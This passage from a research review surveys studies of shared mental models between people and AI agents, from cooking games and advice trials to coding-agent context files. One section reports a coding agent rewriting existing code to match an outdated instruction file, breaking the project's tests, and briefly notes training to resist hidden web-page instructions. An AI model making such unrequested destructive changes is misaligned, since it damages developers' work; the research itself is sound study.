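Even with the module off, the agent could adapt to its partner to some degree. Its history included the person's actions, and another part of its software prompted the language model for ways to coordinate with the person for a higher score. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a separate description of the person to an agent that could already adapt.

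Zhang and colleagues had earlier paired the agent with a teammate that followed fixed rules. In ten games with each version, the average score was 136.0 with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement, but an ordinary t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the improvement was real, human partners may have made the module unnecessary by adapting to whichever version of the agent they had, which a teammate with fixed rules could not do.

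Using best scores could also have hidden a benefit. The researchers chose them to reduce the influence of unusually bad rounds while people were learning, but a good model of a partner may help most by preventing bad rounds, as Socratic's seemed to do in the box-moving task. Average scores over all three rounds would have tested this better.

GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Players noticed that the agent sometimes ignored urgent orders, and some complained that its actions did not match its messages. A stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes and infer more from the same history. But it would still add little when players can see what they need by glancing at the kitchen, so a fair repetition would need both a better model and a task in which partners hold different information.

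### Later agents in the same game

Later work with Overcooked changed how the agent reasons. *DPMT* (2025) presents a theory-of-mind agent built to play with people in real time on three kitchen maps. Its language model chooses from 21 predefined actions, such as cooking a particular soup, so it does not have to plan every step.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) addresses how deeply an agent should reason about its partner. For example, if two cooks meet in a narrow aisle and each predicts that the other will keep walking, both step aside and neither gets through. If each predicts that the other will step aside, they collide. They need compatible predictions, which deeper reasoning on both sides does not guarantee.

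The adaptive agent therefore estimates its partner's level of reasoning from the partner's moves. At level 0 the partner does not model the agent, and at higher levels it reasons more about what the agent will do. The agent gives each level a weight and adjusts the weights as it plays. When the partner was a simple planning program, the average weight on level 0 was 0.93 for one version of the agent and 0.75 for the other. With a partner trained by reinforcement learning, the weights were 0.80 and 0.55. The adaptive agent coordinated better with these programs than the other agents in the comparison did.

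The estimates are imprecise because partners at levels 0 and 2 sometimes make the same moves. People would probably be harder to classify than either program, since they can change their level of reasoning during a game. A person may start by ignoring the agent and later try to work out what it expects.

### Behaviour, understanding and results

The three experiments with detailed results differ in what changed:

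| Experiment | Agent's behaviour | Person's understanding | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-training, compared with ratings | Matched 96% of people's choices instead of 75% | People felt the robot knew their preferences better; their ability to predict it was not tested separately | Less waiting; completion time not evaluated |
| Proactive robots, compared with reactive ones | Reported damage and offered repairs | No change in self-rated awareness of the situation | 36% of tubes repaired instead of 21% |
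| Theory-of-mind module, on or off | About two percentage points more of the work | People felt they understood the agent slightly better | No significant difference in score |

The pattern is consistent with agents improving results simply by doing more useful things at better times. A model of the person may help an agent choose what to do, as when a proactive robot avoids repeating a report. The experiments offer less support for the theory's other claim, that people coordinate better because they can predict the agent.

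The person's understanding of the agent may still matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that people need theory of mind to work well with a language model, because they have to estimate its knowledge and abilities before deciding whether to accept an answer. To test this, researchers would have to improve the person's understanding of the agent without changing the agent's behaviour.

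### Explaining the agent after a round

After-action review is one way to do this. Military teams use it to go over a mission after it ends, first individually and then as a group. They watch recordings, identify errors and ask whether each one came from what someone perceived, what they decided or how they carried it out. The review takes place when nobody is busy, which avoids the problem players had with messages in the burger kitchen.

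Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, adapted the after-action review for a person and an AI agent who have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. The agent can gather materials, make tools and put things in a shared chest, but only the person can place blocks. Afterwards, the person can replay the round from either partner's viewpoint or from above, and ask questions in a chat window. GPT-4 answers the questions using a log of the round and written details of how the agent works.

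One version of the agent follows a decision tree with five phases. It moves to the next phase when a certain proportion of the house is complete, and chooses actions partly based on where the person is and what they seem to be doing. Someone who doesn't know this might be puzzled when the agent suddenly stops collecting a material. If they learn from an explanation that the house has reached the next phase, they have a better model of the agent, even though its rules are the same, and can plan for the change in the next round.

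The explanation also has to be true. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. A false explanation could leave the person more confident but less able to predict the agent. Researchers can check the decision-tree version's explanations against its log, which records the branch the agent followed. The other version uses a language model to interpret the person's instructions and can write new code for unfamiliar requests, so it may not leave an equally simple record of why it acted.

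This kind of learning takes several rounds, and few researchers have studied teams long enough to see it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that most focused on dividing up the work and developing the team, while long-term improvement had received much less attention.

A controlled test of after-action explanation could keep the agent's rules fixed over several rounds. Between rounds, one group would watch the recordings and question the agent through the chat window, while another would watch them for the same amount of time without the chat. Before each new round, everyone would predict what the agent would do in new situations. If the first group made better predictions and then built more of the house, a change in the agent's behavior would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

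## Trials of AI advice and of what people know about the adviser

In the most common kind of decision support, an agent makes a recommendation and a person accepts or overrides it. For example, a doctor may see a prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital and have to decide whether to offer an expensive outpatient programme. The person and the agent hardly need to coordinate their actions, so much of the original theory of shared mental models is of little relevance here. The part that still matters is the person's knowledge of the agent, especially of when it is likely to be wrong.

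### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define an AI system's error boundary as a function f that separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. For a case x, f(x) is T if the system's recommendation h(x) is correct and F if it is not. The person's mental model of the system is a second function, m, and m(x) is T if the person trusts the system in that case.

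When the two functions differ, the person either accepts bad advice (m is T and f is F), which researchers call over-reliance, or rejects good advice (m is F and f is T), which is under-reliance.

The person and the system may also have different information about a case. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed tablets even though the records do not show this, while the system may have newer test results. Errors that follow a clear rule in the system's data can then look random to the doctor.

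Bansal and colleagues expected the boundary's simplicity and randomness to affect how well people learn it. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is a simpler rule than one that adds "and for younger patients with low blood pressure". With a random boundary, the system might err for only 90% of the patients the rule describes, so even someone who knows the rule will sometimes reject good advice.

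### Learning when Marvin is wrong

To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could not judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had generated the correct answers from an arbitrary rule. They could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for using the button. Players could therefore earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

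The researchers recruited 25 online workers for each condition. On average, players came closer to the best possible score as they gained experience. One player's choices show how this happened. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, and after an early loss the player learned to override it on small red ones. The player then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override Marvin on those too, but later accepted its wrong advice on a red one. After about 45 rounds the player had worked out that colour was irrelevant, and made no more mistakes.

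Players earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also tended to earn less when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Randomness had a larger effect when Marvin also erred on objects that did not fit the rule. When it erred on some of the objects that fitted the rule and no others, the share of players who chose correctly still rose with experience. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share stayed near one half.

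The payoffs, rather than learning, may explain part of that last result. With those error rates, accepting advice on an object outside the rule earns an average of (0.85 × 4) − (0.15 × 16) = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never errs outside the rule. Even a player who knew the rule would have gained little by using it. Bansal and colleagues compared players with an ideal player who knew in advance every time Marvin would err, a standard nobody could have matched.

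They also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers from the analysis as likely spam. Some of those workers may have been trying and failing to learn the boundary, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

### An update that makes the team worse

A person who has learned an adviser's error boundary can do worse after the adviser improves. Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects and is wrong about 20 of them, all small circles. A player who knows this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 4 cents for each, or 320 cents in total.

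The developer then releases a version that is right 90% of the time. It is now right about small circles but wrong about ten large squares that the old version got right. A player who still follows the old rule uses the button for the small circles and accepts everything else. The player therefore accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, earning (70 × 4) − (10 × 16) = 120 cents. This is a drop of more than 60%, even though Marvin's error rate has halved.

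| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Player who follows the old rule | Player who accepts everything | Player who knows the current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: wrong about 20 small circles | 80% | $3.20 | $0.00 | $3.20 |
| New: wrong about 10 large squares | 90% | $1.20 | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| Alternative: wrong about 10 small red circles | 90% | $3.20 | $2.00 | $3.60 |

The alternative update in the last row is as accurate as the first but makes no new mistakes, so the old rule remains safe. The two updates differ in compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%, for the first update and 100% for the alternative.

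Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that a more accurate but incompatible update can reduce a team's performance. They recommend training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old one got right. This may make the new version less accurate, which would hurt players who accept everything. In the table, these players gain $2.00 from either update, so compatibility protects only people who have learned something about the adviser. Telling those people about the large squares would be better still, since they would then earn $3.60, but the developer would have to know where the new errors are.

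### What people infer from the errors they see

Marvin's errors were arbitrary, but people have prior expectations about real systems. They tend to assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, which is often false of language models. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surprising errors reduce reliance more than expected ones do.

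In the study, 577 adults in the United States first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one, which earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is what the chance is worth.

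The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger effect. They suggest that people may accept a system whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's if its pattern of errors is clear, as they do with a calculator.

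The bids also responded weakly to the error rate. A person who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool's success rate to continue would bid 45 cents at 90% and 25 cents at 50%. That is a drop of 20 cents, but participants' bids fell by 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves rather than the tool, but the low bids after a single error look like under-reliance. The main comparison, between average bids, can show how much people relied on the tool but not whether they avoided it on the right diagrams.

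Developers could also describe the errors directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed telling users how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases. For language models, researchers have grouped questions that a model is likely to get wrong, had software describe what each group has in common, and taught users the descriptions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach has not fully succeeded in reducing over-reliance. One difficulty is that users have to recognise when a new question belongs to a group, which is harder than recognising a simple shape such as a small circle.

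Two human factors studies also concern patterns of error. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) examines mental models and the performance of human-AI teams, and notes that little earlier research had compared different error patterns. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) used a simulated drone to study how one-sided errors in a collision-avoidance aid affect people's trust and dependence. The direction of the errors matters because people may respond differently to an aid that raises false alarms than to one that misses real dangers, even if both are wrong equally often.

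Researchers measure mental models in different ways, which makes results hard to compare, as with human teams. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) raise this problem in their workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. For advice, the most direct measure is to have people predict whether the adviser will be right.

### Understanding the system and still missing its mistakes

In *From Use to Oversight*, researchers gave 48 people different descriptions of an AI writing assistant, then had them write a cover letter with it. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People whose description led them to think about the system's structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps understanding the assistant made them feel safe enough to stop checking it. Designers who want people to catch mistakes should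 therefore probably explain when the system fails rather than how it works.

Professional knowledge may not protect people from wrong AI advice either. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports that, in a study of nurses assessing patients with AI predictions, accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell sharply when the predictions were wrong. Some of the worst results were on cases that nurses handled easily without AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that when misleading predictions accompanied these cases, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

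The nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, not because the nurses were lazy or had chosen to leave the decision to the AI. If so, a warning about the error boundary might work best before the nurse sees the prediction, or the software could withhold the prediction in cases where its predictions are known to be weak.

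### Correct and incorrect briefings

Walsh's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), came closer to a direct test of a shared model than these experiments, none of which varied both the human and the AI sides of the team. Walsh gave 117 people correct or incorrect information about the task and their AI aid, and varied what the aid took into account about its user.

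Participants had to place an emergency resource on a 10-by-10 map before a storm, 12 times. The value of each square was the sum of its values for population, power cuts, flooding and the storm. The aid drew a box of nine squares around what it calculated to be the best location, and participants saw their score after each placement. Two kinds of square created the misunderstandings:

- Purple squares had been evacuated and cost 25 points. Participants with an incorrect task model read in their instructions that these squares were densely populated and earned 50.
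- Red squares had high values but were too dangerous to use. One version of the aid allowed for this. The other did not, and recommended an unusable square in half of the tasks.

Participants with a correct team model knew that the aid could be wrong and that it valued purple squares differently, though not who was right. Those with an incorrect one had read that the aid was always accurate and had the same information as they did. A quiz after the instructions checked that everyone had absorbed the intended version. There were five groups:

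| Person's task model | Person's model of the aid | Aid's model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Scores ran from 0 to 100. Compared with people whose models were all correct, people who were wrong only about the task scored 12.8 points lower, and people who were also wrong about the aid scored 22.2 points lower. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. The 9.4-point difference between these two groups is the effect of the person's model of the aid. If the five groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 4, so it is probably not due to chance. Of these two groups, the people who were right about the aid also improved faster, and over the 12 tasks they recovered much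 of what they had lost through their mistake about purple squares.

The aid's model of the person raised scores by 5.3 points, with a standard error of 3.8, which is not statistically significant, but it did save work. In preliminary results from the same experiment, reported in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), people whose aid lacked this model took about 8 seconds longer per task and opened maps about five more times. People who understood the aid could make up for the missing model, but only by spending more time and effort.

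Walsh's experiment is some of the best evidence that knowledge of a teammate can improve a joint decision, because it changed what people knew about the aid and kept the aid's recommendations the same. But no group received a neutral description of the aid. The 9.4-point difference is between people given a true warning and people given a false assurance, so it may mostly reflect the harm done by the assurance. The warning also gave people a clue about the task, because learning that the aid values purple squares differently is a reason to doubt one's own information about them.

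The experiment lacked a sixth group, with a correct task model and an incorrect model of the aid, so it cannot show whether knowledge of the aid helps people who already understand the task. The better version of the aid worked from the correct values, so its box should always have contained the best usable square, and it could have placed the resource perfectly by itself. On tasks with this version, the team could at most equal the aid, and the person's mental model could only help them avoid doing worse than the aid would have done alone.

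Two other experiments in the dissertation concern reliance. In one, 178 people placed resources without help, and software classified them by how many of the six maps they seemed to rely on. Ninety of them returned for a second round, in which some had an aid that merged four maps into one, some had an aid that removed half of the squares from consideration, and the rest had no aid. Both aids improved scores and saved time, but it made no difference whether the aid suited the person's own strategy, so inferring that strategy would not have made the aids more useful.

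In the other, 32 people rated how well an AI system had met stated conditions. They were best at recognising complete success or failure. They tended to rate the system too highly when it had met most of the conditions and too harshly when it had met few. Yet they could usually identify which conditions it had missed, although they often overlooked the least important condition, which may explain some of the generous ratings. Walsh calls this pattern of ratings a binary bias and suggests that it could lead people to over-rely on advisers they judge good and neglect those they judge bad, even when they know the error boundary.

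### Two advisers that contradict each other

Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025) adapted this task for a person with two AI advisers. One recommended where to put food and the other where to put a generator. Each also gave the person a summary map that combined flooding with areas closed to access. The 80 participants, in four groups of 20, each made 12 decisions.

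For half the participants, the advisers processed the information the same way and produced identical summary maps, which were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. For the other half, the advisers disagreed. They took turns at being wrong in six tasks, so one of the two maps was always correct. Within each half, one group read beforehand about the advisers' inconsistencies and their effect on the maps, and the other did not.

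This knowledge made no significant difference to scores when the advisers agreed (p = 0.84), but when they disagreed, people who had *not* been told about the inconsistencies scored higher on average. Narayanan and Feigh think the contradictory maps made these people more cautious, since they took longer and opened more maps. The informed group may have started with an "illusion of understanding", a belief that they already knew enough.

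Narayanan and Feigh also report that informed people improved significantly during the disagreement, by about 1.0 point per task, while uninformed people's improvement of about 0.6 was not significant. Each figure has a standard error of 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance and does not show that the informed group would have caught up.

The informed groups decided faster, and during the disagreement they reported less mental effort. They also followed the advisers' suggestions more often, but they were no better at accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Because the advisers failed half the time, following them more often was not obviously an improvement.

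The evidence for all these differences is weaker than the p-values suggest. With 40 people in a comparison, the test statistic that Narayanan and Feigh used cannot exceed 39, yet they report a value of 50 for decision time. They must have counted each person's 12 decisions as if 12 different people had made them. The finding about scores might not be statistically significant if each person were counted only once.

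Together with Walsh's result, the experiment suggests that how people use knowledge of an adviser depends on how they would have acted without it. In Walsh's experiment, people without that knowledge had a false sense of security, and a warning helped. In this experiment, they were suspicious, which happened to be a good response to advisers that were so often wrong.

### When the adviser alone is better

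Walsh, Narayanan and Feigh compared teams with other teams. A harder test is to compare a team with its better member working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did this in a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

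For advice, the average matters less than whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule an adviser, whereas people who are worse than the adviser often overrule it when it is right.

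Some researchers conclude that people need better knowledge of their advisers. Anthis and colleagues list people's failure to respond appropriately to AI errors among the reasons why teams perform worse than their better member. On this view, the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly tested people who knew little about the error boundary, so the results are weak evidence of what informed people could achieve. The game with Marvin shows the possible gain. When Marvin is 80% accurate, a player who accepts everything or always presses the button earns nothing, but one who knows the boundary earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

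The opposing argument is that this gain shrinks as the adviser becomes more accurate. Under the same rules, knowing the boundary adds $1.60 per 100 objects at 90% accuracy and $0.16 at 99%.

A large gap in accuracy between the partners also limits what a person can add by choosing between two finished answers. Suppose that a diagnostic system is right in 80% of hard cases and a physician working alone in 40%, and that their errors are unrelated. At least one of them is right in 1 − (0.20 × 0.60) = 88% of cases, so a physician who always knew which answer to believe would raise the system's accuracy by eight percentage points. However, when only one of them is right, it is the system about six times out of seven. A physician who overruled the system in a random fifth of all cases would reduce accuracy from 80% to 72%.

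Eight points could still save many lives. In practice, the figure would be zero if physicians solved only cases that the system also solved, and larger than eight if they had information that the system lacked, such as how a patient has behaved on previous visits. The cost of an error matters too. If accepting bad advice from a 99% accurate Marvin cost $16 instead of 16 cents, a player who accepted everything would lose about $12 per 100 objects, while one who knew the boundary would still earn $3.96.

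People get few chances to learn where a very accurate adviser fails. The player who worked out that Marvin failed on small circles needed about five costly mistakes to learn this. With an adviser that errs once in 100 cases, five mistakes take about 500 cases, and the developer may well have released a new version by then. Experience would be too slow, so people would have to learn about such an adviser mostly from the developer's tests or from a signal that accompanies each recommendation.

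## Observation, recordings and benchmarks of work with language-model agents

Agents built on language models now work on tasks that last for days, such as writing software or analysing data, often while their human colleagues are doing other work. A language model does not retain information between sessions by itself, so teams record their goals, plans and decisions in files that the agent reads before it starts. Part of the team's shared mental model is then in files rather than in anyone's head, and these files can go out of date without any visible sign.

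An agent's information can become outdated even within one session. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent looking after an online shop read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When they asked about an order of 60, it answered that the order did not qualify, because its conversation history still contained the old figure.

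### Three teams and their records

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research give the most detailed account of work with language-model agents. They studied two teams and described their own experience as a third case.

The first was a small scientific team working with biological data. The researchers interviewed four members and observed five working sessions between March and June 2026. The team kept slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, and the answers helped the team settle a written specification for the code. Three members gave three different answers to one question. The specification recorded the team's decisions, but often not the discussion that led to them. A colleague who took over an analysis could therefore see what the agent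 had done without knowing why.

The second team, whose seven participants worked on machine learning, set written objectives every quarter and planned its work in two-week cycles. Although the wording of the objectives did not change, members sometimes developed different ideas of what came first or what would count as success without realizing it. They often discovered this only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

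In the third case, the researchers stored their own goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts in a repository they called the Assembly. Their agents consulted the goals and specifications first. The team's ideas kept developing in meetings and in conversations with agents, but the goal files often stayed the same. To prepare for a meeting with an engineering stakeholder, for example, the team wrote a goal file, used an agent to turn it into a specification, and had another agent make a presentation from both. Soon after the meeting, the two files were only of historical interest, but an agent could still treat them as current unless someone marked them as historical.

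Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle: build, act, drift and rebuild. People and agents first build enough common understanding to begin. As their actions change the situation, their interpretations drift apart, and they have to rebuild that understanding before they can safely continue. Some drift is harmless or even useful, since specialists need not see everything alike. Rebuilding matters most when someone is about to act on a possibly outdated record and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. A typical example is handing a task to a colleague.

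The cases illustrate this framework but do not test it, as Lindley and colleagues acknowledge. They involve real projects, recent tools and months of work. But the study had no comparison group, such as similar teams that kept no common repository or never stopped to rebuild their understanding, and it did not measure decision quality. The agent's questions clearly exposed a disagreement in the scientific team, but it is unknown whether they led to a better analysis.

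### Instruction files for coding agents

Software projects offer firmer evidence because researchers can compare a file's contents with the code. Many developers write context files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, treated these files as part of the knowledge that developers and agents need to share, and checked them in 3,346 open-source projects.

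Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the files' 41,090 statements about file and folder locations were wrong. When a change to the code made a statement out of date, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, usually as part of the same change. The other 39% were still wrong when the study ended, typically 59 days after the change. The researchers could follow a typical statement for only 1.7 months, so they may have missed statements that went out of date later.

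Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. One project banned a library from its business code, which already used it in 107 places. In most of these cases, the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file, so the rule described the program the team wanted, not an earlier version of it. A human colleague would often know that a change was under way, but an agent has only the rule and the code that contradicts it.

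Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what coding agents do when a project's instruction file disagrees with its code. They built 40 small projects in which the code followed one convention and the file prescribed another, such as a different way of reporting progress. They then had Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed code that was already there so that it followed the file, and all but three of these 20 projects then failed their own tests.

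Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text they find while using tools, so that a hidden message on a web page cannot take control of them. An outdated line in an instruction file gets the same priority. When the researchers added one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

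That sentence works when the file is the outdated source, as it always was in this experiment. In a project like those Ghimire and Damian found, it could lead an agent to keep using a library that the team is trying to remove. Neither the file nor the code is safe to follow in every case, so the agent needs to know which one reflects the team's current intention. This supports Lindley and colleagues' argument that access to common records is not enough.

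These mistakes also occur in ordinary development. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that a specification for a combat system still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced. An agent relied on this specification and connected the damage calculations to obsolete code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

### Whether the files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared agents with and without context files, the comparison missing from the field cases. They ran four agents on 300 established programming tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

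Context files written by a language model lowered success by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. They raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by the developers raised success by 2.4%, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and raised cost by up to 19%.

The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, for instance, they used it 1.6 times per task, but they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them reach the relevant code sooner, probably because they could find their way around without such descriptions.

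A smaller study with newer models had a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. With the context file always in view, Claude Code's success rate was 56% instead of 53%, and Codex's was 57% instead of 59%. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, since Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also found that attempts that almost succeeded failed because of faulty programming or design choices, not because the agent lacked a fact about the project.

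One file, which included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With it, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner, but this comparison covered only five tasks.

These experiments test something narrower than a shared mental model. The agents worked alone, so nobody could benefit from predicting their actions, and tests of a program's behaviour do not measure whether its code follows the team's conventions. A file that made an agent's work easier for colleagues to review would not have improved the agent's score for doing so. The results do show that written knowledge adds little to an agent's success when the agent can get the same knowledge from the code.

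### Moves to check understanding

People maintain common ground partly by asking what the other person meant. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether language models do this. They took 300 conversations in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own reply to the conversation so far, then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

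The language models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such a move. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their replies and GPT-3.5 in 11%. A prompt designed to correct this raised the model's rate to 42%, well above the human rate. Asking follow-up questions often therefore does not mean that a model asks them when a person would.

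GPT-3.5 is now old, but later studies have found similar results. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed real conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

The difference in clarification is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares users with assistants. In one set of conversations where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The gap in follow-up questions is stronger evidence, since users asked only 1.7 times as many as these human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of chats, the chance that a user had to correct or repeat something rose from 12% at the start to 30% after they had done so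 once.

The researchers used these logs to build Rifts, a benchmark of about 1,800 tasks that call for selective use of clarification and follow-up questions. Most leading models of early 2025 did badly on it. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) summarises more recent findings that models still rarely start to repair a misunderstanding and that their clarifying questions often do not follow human patterns.

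*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that people who answer a model's clarifying questions may feel better understood and so check its answer less carefully, even if the answer is wrong. Players in the burger-kitchen experiment also felt better understood by the agent with a theory-of-mind module, but they did not score higher.

### A puzzle for a person and a model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and describes it in text messages to a Worker, who has to find those pieces among 24, many of which look alike, and arrange them. The same pieces recur in four puzzles, so partners who settle on a name such as "the spiral" should get faster.

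Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper received pictures of the Worker's progress. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern was exactly right, how many words the partners used, how they referred to the pieces, and how often they made clarifications or repairs. They compared the results with their expectations from earlier research on human pairs.

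| Expectation | Result with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| More correct puzzles when the Helper can see the Worker's progress | Confirmed (p < 0.001) |
| Fewer errors with practice | No significant improvement |
| More words when the Helper cannot see it | No significant difference |
| More clarification and repair when the Helper cannot see it | Significantly less |
| A growing common vocabulary | The number of phrases that both partners used fell |

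The messages show some of what went wrong. One person asked the model, which was acting as Helper, whether a piece was in the right place. It replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. In another pair, the person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. People adapted more than the model did. Some adopted the model's identification numbers for the pieces, although they had to remember them or look them up.

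This study has both a comparison group and an objective result, which the field cases lack. But it varied whether the Helper could see the Worker's progress, and a Helper who sees a misplaced piece can have it moved without understanding the Worker any better. The gain may therefore come from information alone, as it may have with Socratic's view of the whole board. The study also had no human pairs for direct comparison, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently from GPT-4.1.

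### People's mental models, action by action

To share a person's mental model, an agent has to infer it from what the person says and does. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents data recorded to test how well language models can do this. Fifty people worked in pairs on the Map Task, in which a Guide describes a route in text messages and a Follower, whose map shows the landmarks but not the route, tries to draw it.

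The software briefly interrupted participants at three points to ask about the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning. Afterwards, participants reviewed their actions with screenshots and chose a label for each of the three. They could record, for example, that the partner had "understood and aligned" or was waiting for more information. The resulting dataset contains 2,987 actions, each with the mental model the participant reported. Memory and hindsight may have affected these reports, although the earlier answers were there to help.

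Chen and colleagues then gave language models a session's history and had them predict the next label. The table shows the accuracy range for four models that had no special training on the data, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows how often the most common label occurred in the test sessions, averaged over both roles.

| What the model had to predict | Followers | Guides | Most common label |
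|---|---|---|---|
| The person's view of the team's goal | 64–75% | 35–56% | 57% |
| The person's view of the partner | 67–76% | 34–58% | 65% |
| The person's reasoning about their own action | 52–60% | 23–32% | 42% |

A program that always guessed the most common label would do better than these models at predicting the Guides, unless Guides chose very different labels from Followers. Guides only send messages, so the recordings omit much of their planning. Training on the recordings helped one small model, which reached 81% to 88% on the Followers' view of the goal, but a larger model with the same training reached only 55%.

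The researchers also tested whether knowing a person's mental model helps predict what the person will do. Giving GPT-5.5 the Follower's own labels raised its accuracy in predicting the type of the next action by only two percentage points, from 56% to 58% when the Guide could see the drawing and from 59% to 61% when the Guide could not.

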